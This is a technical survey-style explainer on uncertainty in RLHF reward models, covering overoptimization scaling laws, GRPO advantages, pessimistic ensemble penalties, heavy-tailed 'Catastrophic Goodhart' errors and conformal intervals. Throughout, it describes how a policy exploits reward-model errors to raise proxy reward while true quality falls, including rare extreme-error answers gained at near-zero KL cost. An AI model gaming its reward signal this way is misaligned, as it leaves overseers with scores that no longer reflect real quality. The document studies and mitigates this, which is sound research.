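# Calibrated uncertainty about reward models during training: methods and evidence

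## How reward models are trained and why their errors get exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the process into three steps. First, developers teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

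Developers use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. A training run produces far more answers than annotators could read, so a learned score, called the proxy reward, replaces their judgment. The proxy only roughly matches the true reward, which is the quality developers care about. Training raises the proxy wherever it can, including where it is wrong. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate how far a score can be trusted, but it remains unclear whether each one limits the damage from these errors or only improves a measurement on fixed data.

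### From one comparison to a score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists several answers that a language model gave to a riddle used in its experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" One answer is "A sponge", and another describes a pipe that has trouble staying full. If an annotator prefers the sponge to the pipe, the training set gains one row with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The row doesn't record whether the choice was obvious or close to a coin flip.

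A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores the sponge answer 2.1 and the pipe answer 0.7, the formula converts the gap of 1.4 into a probability of about 80% that a person would choose the sponge answer. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a developer can interpret a raw score of 2.1 only by comparing it with another answer's score.

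Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human's choice. If the model gave that choice 80%, the loss is 0.22. If the annotator had chosen the other response, which the model gave only 20%, the loss would be about 1.6. The size of the gradient on the score gap is one minus the probability of the recorded choice, so it is about 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Surprising labels therefore change the model most, whether the model was wrong or the annotator made a mistake.

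### Training a policy against the scores

If developers simply maximized the score, the policy could wander anywhere that scores well, including into gibberish. The usual objective therefore adds a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's output distribution moves from that of the model it started from:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(p/q), where p is the policy's probability of giving an answer and q is the starting model's. It is zero when the two distributions match. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.0, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that answer is 0.3.

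The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this policy as an idealized stand-in for reinforcement learning. Under this policy, a modest scoring error can greatly change how often an answer is produced. If the reward model overrates one answer by 0.3 and β is 0.1, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one grow by a factor of e³, or about 20.

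Real training moves toward this optimum in small steps. The policy answers a prompt several times, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the good ones more likely. The size and direction of each update depend on the advantage, meaning how much better an answer scored than a baseline for the same prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a separate network to estimate the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced an algorithm that drops this network, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one prompt and standardizes their scores:

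advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four answers with scores of 2.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.67. Their advantages are +1.64, −0.15, −0.45 and −1.04, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would stay the same if the differences between the four scores were ten times smaller. A group whose scores barely differ, so that their order may be noise, therefore influences the policy as much as a group with a clear winner. Lambert describes this bias toward prompts with little variation, and also a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division. But Dr. GRPO gives less weight to hard questions that only one or two sampled answers get right.

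Best-of-n sampling puts the same pressure on a reward model without training the policy. The developer draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The selected answers follow a different distribution from the policy's, and the conventional formula for the KL divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms) for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The divergence grows slowly, but drawing 1,000 answers instead of 10 gives a hundred times as many chances to find one that the reward model overrates.

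### The founding measurement of overoptimization

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but that reward no longer tracks the goal.

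Researchers had often seen this happen before 2022, but they had not measured it carefully because tracking true quality through a whole training run takes a very large number of human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, and checked the gold score along the way. Because the gold model played no part in the optimization, its score could show when the proxy had gone wrong.

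Gold reward rose at first, peaked and then declined, while proxy reward went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the early climb and b the later decline, and for best-of-n the peak falls at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

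The riddle shows the decline on a single prompt. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was the sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on a single prompt therefore fluctuate, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

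Ordinary selection explains part of the shortfall in true reward, but not its decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, picking high-scoring answers selects for noise as well as quality. When the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the real share of any gain in proxy reward is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half the gain is real. Because this share is always positive, noise of this kind would never make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, the change in the answers being scored as the policy moves away from the data on which the reward model was trained. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

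Larger reward models were less vulnerable to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the constant a was nearly the same at every size, while b shrank steadily as the reward model grew, so larger proxies mainly slowed the decline in gold score. More data also helped, though less consistently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on four times as many improved it a lot. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL distance.

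In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger KL penalty stopped it sooner, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the design with openly available models and mislabeled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, raising the penalty weight to 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced final performance. The penalty restrains the policy whether or not the reward model's scores are sound, which is the practical reason for wanting to know which scores to doubt.

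Later work has extended the 2022 result more than revised it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model, and found that its error was half that of a quadratic fit. Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of data, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Consistent with this, their theory predicts that the KL distance a policy can usefully move grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would allow only about 2.3 more nats. They tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, not by training a policy.

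A gold reward model may share errors with the proxies trained on its labels, in which case the experiment understates the problem. It also cannot capture any difference between what annotators mark and what people want. Evidence from human labels supports the same conclusion, however. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a policy against one reward model, the policy's gains stopped carrying over to the other after around 150,000 training samples.

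### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model can be uncertain for two reasons. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from real disagreement or noise in human judgments, and more data would not remove it. For example, people will disagree about which of two short poems is better, however many of them you ask. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among annotators at only 60% to 75%.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant data, and more of that data would reduce it. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons between answers of a paragraph or two might have to score a ten-page answer. Annotators might agree completely about that answer, but the reward model has had no comparisons from which to learn their judgment.

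An ordinary Bradley-Terry score does not distinguish disagreement among people from epistemic uncertainty, which is the model's own lack of knowledge. A predicted preference of 50% can mean that people are evenly divided or that the model lacks relevant data. If people are evenly divided, the answers are about equally good and the policy may choose either. If the model lacks data, one answer may be much worse, and a high score for it is dangerous. Overoptimization is mostly an epistemic problem, because optimization moves the policy toward answers unlike the ones that people compared.

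One way to keep the distinction is to attach a range to each score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, turns such ranges into bounds on the preference probability. If the sponge's score of 2.1 and the pipe's score of 0.7 could each be off by 0.5 in either direction, the gap between them lies between 0.4 and 2.4, and the probability that a person prefers the sponge lies between 60% and 92%. The central estimate is still 80%, but a training algorithm can now treat this pair differently from one with a range of 79% to 81%.

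### Calibration and its limits

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the pairs where a reward model gives its favored answer an 80% chance, people should choose that answer about 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts held-out pairs into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs. With 100 invented pairs:

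| Pairs in bin | Average stated probability | How often people agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 20 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15, or 7 points. This reward model is overconfident, most of all in its highest-confidence predictions.

A reward model can have a low calibration error and still be of little use. One that put 60% on its favorite in every pair, and was right 60% of the time, would have an error of zero. It is also possible to lower the error without changing anything about training. After their experiments were over, Gao and colleagues recalibrated their proxies by multiplying all the scores by a constant, and noted that this could not affect best-of-n. The highest of n scores is still the highest after rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change GRPO's advantages either,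 because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. Calibration can only change what the policy learns if it changes some scores relative to others, or changes how the algorithm uses them.

Distribution shift is a deeper problem. Expected calibration error is an average over held-out pairs, which normally come from the same source as the training pairs, but optimization does not sample from that source. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a quirk that the reward model greatly overrates. Such answers appear in about one held-out pair in 500, so they can change the expected calibration error by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. But best-of-n with n = 1,000 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such answer, and will pick one if it does. Reinforcement learning makes the quirk more common with every update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook,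 gives this as a reason not to treat RLHF as supervised learning with a different loss, and calls for held-out human judgments and calibration checks on the final system.

Held-out measures still have some value. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them, and found weak evidence for this. Fresh data helps more directly. If developers periodically collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model, the held-out pairs also reflect those answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, the 2022 formula predicts that splitting a run into k such rounds raises the final gold reward by b × d × log k. The researchers did not test this prediction, and each round requires another batch of human labels.

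### Where a pipeline can record trust

Developers can account for uncertainty in the loss that trains the reward model, in the score, or in the decision whether to use the score. The loss can require a wider score gap for pairs of answers on which every annotator agreed than for pairs on which they disagreed. The reward model can output a range for the score, based for instance on disagreement within an ensemble of reward models or on a Bayesian output layer. The training algorithm can then subtract a penalty from the score when the range is wide, an approach called pessimism. The pipeline can also discard a doubtful score or send the answer to a stronger judge.

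Each of these settings can apply to a single example or to a whole domain. A developer might estimate the uncertainty of every answer separately, or might decide that the reward model is reliable on summaries but poor on legal advice, and discount all its legal scores by the same amount. Discounting by domain is less precise, but it requires only a test set for each domain, while the per-answer approach requires accurate uncertainty estimates for individual answers.

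The reward model's loss is fixed before policy training starts, so it can only reflect doubts about comparisons that people have already made. A penalty on the score, or a rule for ignoring it, instead applies to the answers the policy is currently producing, and could in principle become stricter as those answers become more unusual. This works only if the uncertainty estimate stays informative on answers where the reward model does not.

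## Theory: how far an uncertain reward should be discounted

The right discount for an uncertain score depends on how the errors arise and on whether the developer wants the best average quality or wants above all to avoid bad answers. Even with a perfect estimate of the score's uncertainty, a developer would need to consider both to decide how many points to subtract. In simple cases, one can calculate the right discount.

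### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose best-of-n sampling draws 100 answers whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model adds an independent standard normal error to each. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 3.5 on average. Because the two variances are equal, half of that score reflects true quality on average, as shown in the previous section, so the winner's expected true quality is about 1.8.

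Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. The reward model in the example is unbiased, since its errors average to zero over all the answers. The disappointment comes from choosing the highest score, which tends to belong to an answer with a lucky error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the size of the effect for normal distributions:

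overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the score variance that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. In the example, their product is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51, or about 1.8.

In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the developer replaces each score with the posterior mean, the expected quality given the score. If quality is standard normal, the posterior mean is the score divided by (1 + error variance). In the example, this halves every score, so the developer expects the winner's quality to be 1.8, which is correct on average.

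Halving every score, though, changes neither the best-of-n winner nor GRPO's advantages. In the KL-penalized objective, it has the same effect as doubling β. The posterior mean changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one answer scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.4 with an error variance of 0.25. Their posterior means are 1.5 and 1.9, so the second answer is the better choice. The noisier score takes the larger discount even though the developer is risk-neutral. A noisy score of −3.0 would rise to −1.5 by the same rule.

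Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction on loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the best rewrite's real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. Shrinking the measured advantages, using noise estimates from the loop's own logs, brought their mean to within 0.6 points of the held-out value, compared with 5.0 points without shrinking. But over whole runs, accepting rewrites based on posterior means produced final instructions no better than those from keeping whatever scored higher.

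### Reasons to go below the posterior mean

A developer who trusts the posterior and wants the highest average quality should discount the reward only as far as its posterior mean. The usual training objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same objective with the mean reward in place of the score. Any further discount lowers expected quality.

*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) makes a stronger case against pessimism. It judges a choice among actions with uncertain rewards by its regret, which is how far the chosen action falls short of the one that turns out to be best. The paper proves that penalizing uncertainty can increase regret even in very simple problems, because an uncertain action may also turn out to be very good. Suppose answer A is worth exactly 1.0, and answer B has a posterior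 mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves B with 0.2, so a pessimist chooses A and has a 10% chance of regret above 1.48. Choosing B would lower that threshold to 1.08.

This argument requires a correct posterior, and a reward model's posterior is often wrong. In the best-of-100 example, suppose the developer believes the error variance is 1 when it is really 3. The winner now scores about 5.0. The developer halves this and expects 2.5, but its true value averages only about 1.25. Distribution shift causes this kind of mistake, because the error variance may be much larger on the answers the policy produces later than on the reward model's training data, where the developer measured it. Discounting unusual answers more heavily is a crude way to allow for this.

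Risk aversion can also justify pessimism when the posterior is correct. A developer may consider one dangerous piece of medical advice worse than several mediocre answers, and so accept a lower average reward to get fewer dangerous answers. The size of this discount depends on the developer's priorities, and preference data cannot determine it.

### One formula for several discounts

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a pessimistic reward from a worst-case argument. It starts with a reward model that gives each answer a probability distribution p over rewards. With an ensemble of ten reward models, for example, p could assign 10% probability to each of the ten scores.

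To reduce p to a single number, they imagine an adversary who replaces it with a less favorable distribution Q. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between Q and p, so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

effective reward = minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, shows that r + β log(Q(r)/p(r)) must be the same for every reward r. The adversary's best choice is therefore

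Q(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β) / C

where C is the average of e^(−r/β) under p. Low rewards gain probability and high rewards lose it. Under this Q, the logarithm of Q/p is −r/β − log C, so the adversary's cost is minus the average reward under Q, minus β log C. Adding the average reward cancels the first part and leaves

effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, which means that a policy with more freedom to move also faces larger discounts. They do this for simplicity, and the two weights could differ.

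Coste and colleagues had earlier proposed three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble, and each one is a special case of this formula or an approximation to it. Mean aggregation uses the average score. It is the limit for very large β, when the adversary cannot afford to change anything. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, which is the limit as β approaches zero and changes become free. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is a constant that the developer chooses. It comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

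effective reward = mean − variance/(2β) + third central moment/(6β²) − …

If p is normal, all terms beyond the variance are zero, so the rule is exact with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the rule is an approximation that works well when β is large compared with the spread of the scores.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ensemble of ten in which eight members score a suspect answer high and two score it low. If the eight give it 2 and the two give it −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

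| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | −1.84 | −11.60 |

At β = 10 the two formulas nearly agree. At β = 1 the variance formula is less pessimistic than the exact one. At β = 0.25 the variance formula gives −3.92, far below every score in the ensemble, while the exact value cannot fall below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and a few members are not enough to estimate the later terms of the expansion. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for an ensemble of five. A developer who uses the variance formula with a small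 β could stop the reward from falling below the lowest member's score.

The same paper derives a second formula with the opposite sign. Here, Hahami and colleagues treat e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer counts as optimal, average this probability over the uncertain reward, and apply Bayes' rule with the starting model as the prior. The result is

effective reward = β log E[e^(r/β)]

which is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises the reward. For the ensemble above with β = 1, it gives +1.78.

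As the previous section explained, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling. With β = 1, the multiplier would be 7.4 for eight members of the ensemble and 0.14 for the other two. The Bayesian formula takes the ordinary average of these multipliers, 5.9. Using the mean reward is equivalent to taking their geometric mean, 3.3, and the pessimistic formula takes their harmonic mean, 0.63. All three use the same ten scores, so the scores cannot show which is right, and the developer chooses by deciding whether to guard against an adversary.

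### Guarantees for learning from comparisons

Pessimism is better justified when the developer wants a guarantee that holds whatever the true reward is. Petrik and colleagues average over possible true rewards given one dataset. The guarantees below instead fix the true reward, possibly an unfavorable one, and consider the random datasets it might generate.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. They fit the weights to n comparisons by maximum likelihood, the standard method, and then construct a region around the estimate that contains the true weights with high probability. The value of each policy is its average reward under the least favorable weights in that region:

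pessimistic value = estimated value − radius × coverage term

The region's radius shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The coverage term is large when a policy's answers have features about which the comparisons provide little information. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

If the true weights lie in the region, a policy's pessimistic value cannot exceed its true value. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the best policy's pessimistic value. That pessimistic value is lower than the best policy's true value by at most twice the radius times the best policy's coverage term. The data therefore only have to cover good answers. A bad answer that nobody compared cannot do much harm, because its uncertainty keeps its pessimistic value low.

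Maximum likelihood alone does not discount uncertain rewards. An answer that appeared in one comparison and won it by luck gets the highest reward the model allows, and a policy that maximizes estimated reward will choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which the policy based on maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, regardless of the number of comparisons, n. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

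The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the reward is linear in fixed features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not apply directly to a neural network, and they suggest keeping the policy close to its starting point as a rough substitute. The radius also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. If rewards can range from -5 to 5, this factor is about 150, and canceling it would take more than 20,000 times as many comparisons.

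Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, drop the linear assumption and derive a method that is easy to run. Their policy competes against an adversary that picks a reward function both to fit the human comparisons and to give the policy's answers a low reward relative to those of a baseline policy, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. The adversary can choose the worst case where the comparisons leave the reward undetermined, but has little freedom elsewhere.

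Solving this contest directly would be difficult, so Liu and colleagues simplify it. They first swap the order, so that the adversary chooses a reward function and the policy responds. The best response to any fixed reward is the familiar exponential formula, which they invert to write the reward in terms of the policy:

reward = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt

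Substituting this into the objective removes the reward model and leaves two losses. One is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other is a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the baseline answers. Developers already used such supervised losses, and the derivation shows that adding one to DPO amounts to pessimism about the reward.

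A small example from the paper shows what the supervised loss adds. Three possible answers, a, b and c, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is a comparison in which a beat b. The policy can minimize the DPO loss by never producing b, but the loss does not determine how to divide the remaining probability between a and c. The policy could still produce c half the time, although c is the worst answer and appears in no comparison. Adding a supervised loss on a moves all the probability to a.

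The coverage assumption is again one-sided. Liu and colleagues require that, for any reward function the adversary might choose, the error on the difference in reward between a target policy's answers and the baseline's is at most a fixed multiple of the function's typical error on the comparison data. If this holds for a good target policy, the bound on the trained policy's shortfall against that target shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The constants are again too large for the bound to be useful in practice. With rewards between 0 and 5 and a million comparisons, it exceeds the entire range of the reward. Swapping the order in which the policy and the adversary choose also requires the set of reward functions to be convex or nearly so, which is true of linear models but not of neural networks in general. The theory therefore explains why the supervised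 loss might help, but experiments have to justify using it on a large language model. Liu and colleagues found that it improved on plain DPO when they trained 7-billion-parameter chat models.

Explicit pessimism may be unnecessary when the objective includes a KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the plain maximum likelihood estimate then matches the best known guarantees for pessimistic methods. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy can raise or lower an answer's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the starting model. An answer whose reward is overestimated by chance can therefore gain probability, but it cannot completely displace the other answers.

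This does not contradict the four-answer example, in which the policy maximizes reward without a KL penalty. Wu and colleagues also include the KL penalty in the objective by which they judge the policy, whereas Liu and colleagues judge theirs by true reward alone. The protection weakens quickly as β falls. The limit on the probability ratio is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and the paper's bound for online learning grows by the same factor. Pessimism therefore adds little when the KL penalty is strong, but this theorem gives no practical reason to omit it when the penalty is weak.

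### Errors that every ensemble member shares

All the ensemble rules measure uncertainty by how much the members' scores differ. If every member overrates an answer by 3 points, those differences don't change, so the effective reward rises by exactly 3 points at every value of β. Even worst-case optimization doesn't correct the error, because the lowest score is also 3 points too high. Shared errors are likely when the members learn from the same comparisons and start from the same pretrained model. Hahami and colleagues note that ensembles can share failure modes.

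In the best-of-100 example, suppose half of the error variance is common to all members and the other half is independent. Averaging a very large ensemble removes the independent half. The winner then scores about 3.1, but its true value is about 2.0, compared with 1.8 for a single reward model and 2.5 for a perfect one. The score still overstates the true value by about one point, and differences among the members do not reveal this error. Subtracting a multiple of the variance would not help either, because in this example the members differ by the same amount on every answer, so the ranking stays the same.

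Another approach penalizes answers for being unusual rather than for causing disagreement between reward models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each answer's score. They prove that in a simplified linear setting this improves on plain best-of-n by an amount that grows with √(log n), though they call the assumptions somewhat strong. On grade-school math problems, the method raised best-of-512 accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. It can lower the score of an unusual answer that every reward model overrates, but it also penalizes unusual answers that are good.

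### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In the examples so far, the errors were normally distributed, so very large ones were extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. It proves that with such errors a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the starting model.

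In the proof, the policy raises the probability of a few extreme answers. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of proxy reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. It can gain the same amount by producing errors above one million once in 100,000 answers, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were standard normal, a policy could gain at most 0.55 and 0.02 points from error at these two divergences. So a KL penalty limits how much a policy can exploit normal errors, but with heavy tails the policy can gain a huge false reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

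This proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would keep growing. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit.

That result requires the error to be independent of true quality. In one of the paper's examples, true quality is standard normal. The reward model adds an error with a variance of 4 to answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and scores all other answers perfectly. Average true quality is 0.74 among answers with a proxy score above 1, but 0.32 among those with a score above 4, since nearly all of the latter are middling answers with large positive errors. Overoptimization occurs here without heavy tails, and Kwa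 and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. An uncertainty penalty would help in this case, because the unreliable scores all belong to an identifiable group of answers.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. A search for high-scoring sequences found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from that model, and would raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed more extreme scores.

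Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, but it also removes the incentive to pursue real gains above the cap. The pessimistic formula also offers some protection, unless the members of an ensemble all make the same extreme error. If one of ten members scores an answer at 1,000 and the other nine score it at 0, the mean is 100, the exact effective reward at β = 1 is 0.11, and the variance formula gives about −45,000. If all ten score it at 1,000, all three formulas give 1,000.

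## Conformal intervals: what the guarantees cover

Every discount in the previous section depends on an estimate of how wrong a score might be. Conformal prediction gets this estimate from errors on held-out examples, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. It turns each score into an interval and guarantees the coverage, which is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds on average over answers like the held-out ones, but a policy in training produces answers that are less and less like them.

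### From held-out errors to an interval

Suppose a reward model predicts the rating, from 0 to 10, that people would give an answer. The developer sets aside a calibration set of 99 rated answers not used in training. For each one, the developer computes a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the prediction fits the actual rating. The simplest such score is the absolute difference between the two ratings.

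For 90% coverage, the developer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors as the threshold. If the threshold is 1.2, a new answer with a predicted rating of 6.0 gets an interval from 4.8 to 7.2. With n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This procedure is called split conformal prediction because it splits the labeled data between training and calibration.

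The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. The interval contains the new rating if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only increase the coverage. The proof needs no assumptions about the reward model, so it holds even for a very bad one, although the intervals will be wide.

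The interval covers the label, which here is an annotator's rating. If annotators consistently overrate confident answers, the interval will contain their inflated ratings 90% of the time.

### Average coverage and its gaps

Average coverage of 90% can hide large differences between domains. If 80% of prompts are casual chat and 20% are legal questions, intervals that cover 97% of chat ratings and 62% of legal ratings have an average coverage of 90%. A developer can fix this by calibrating each domain separately, so that the guarantee applies within each one. This requires enough labeled answers in every domain, and it does not guarantee 90% coverage for each kind of legal question.

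Coverage for each individual answer is even harder to guarantee, because a calibration set rarely contains the same answer twice. Methods for doing so need further assumptions about how errors vary between answers.

Selecting answers by their score also breaks the guarantee, even if the policy never changes. In the previous section's best-of-100 example, an interval of 1.64 points on either side of the score covers the true quality of 90% of all answers, but it covers the selected answer's true quality only about 44% of the time.

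### Interval width as noise in the advantage

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal intervals to shrink the GRPO advantages of answers whose scores are uncertain. The method, UARM, requires numerical ratings rather than comparisons. Its reward model has several outputs, called quantile heads, each estimating a different quantile of the ratings an answer might receive. For the 90% quantile, the training loss penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate toward a level that 90% of ratings fall below. The median serves as the score.

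The quantiles divide the rating scale into bins of roughly equal probability, which are narrow where the model is confident. Each calibration answer's nonconformity score is the smallest number of bins for which the narrowest run of that many adjacent bins contains the actual rating. The usual rule then selects a threshold. If the threshold is 9, a new answer's interval is its narrowest run of 9 adjacent bins, so the width varies from answer to answer.

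Pan and colleagues prove average coverage using the exchangeability argument. They also prove that coverage approaches the target for almost every individual answer as the calibration set grows, assuming that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones. Because of that assumption, the second result doesn't help a developer who doubts the reward model's estimates on unusual answers. The interval widths mainly reflect how much ratings vary among similar training examples, which is largely aleatoric uncertainty. The training loss doesn't force the intervals to widen on answers unlike any in the data.

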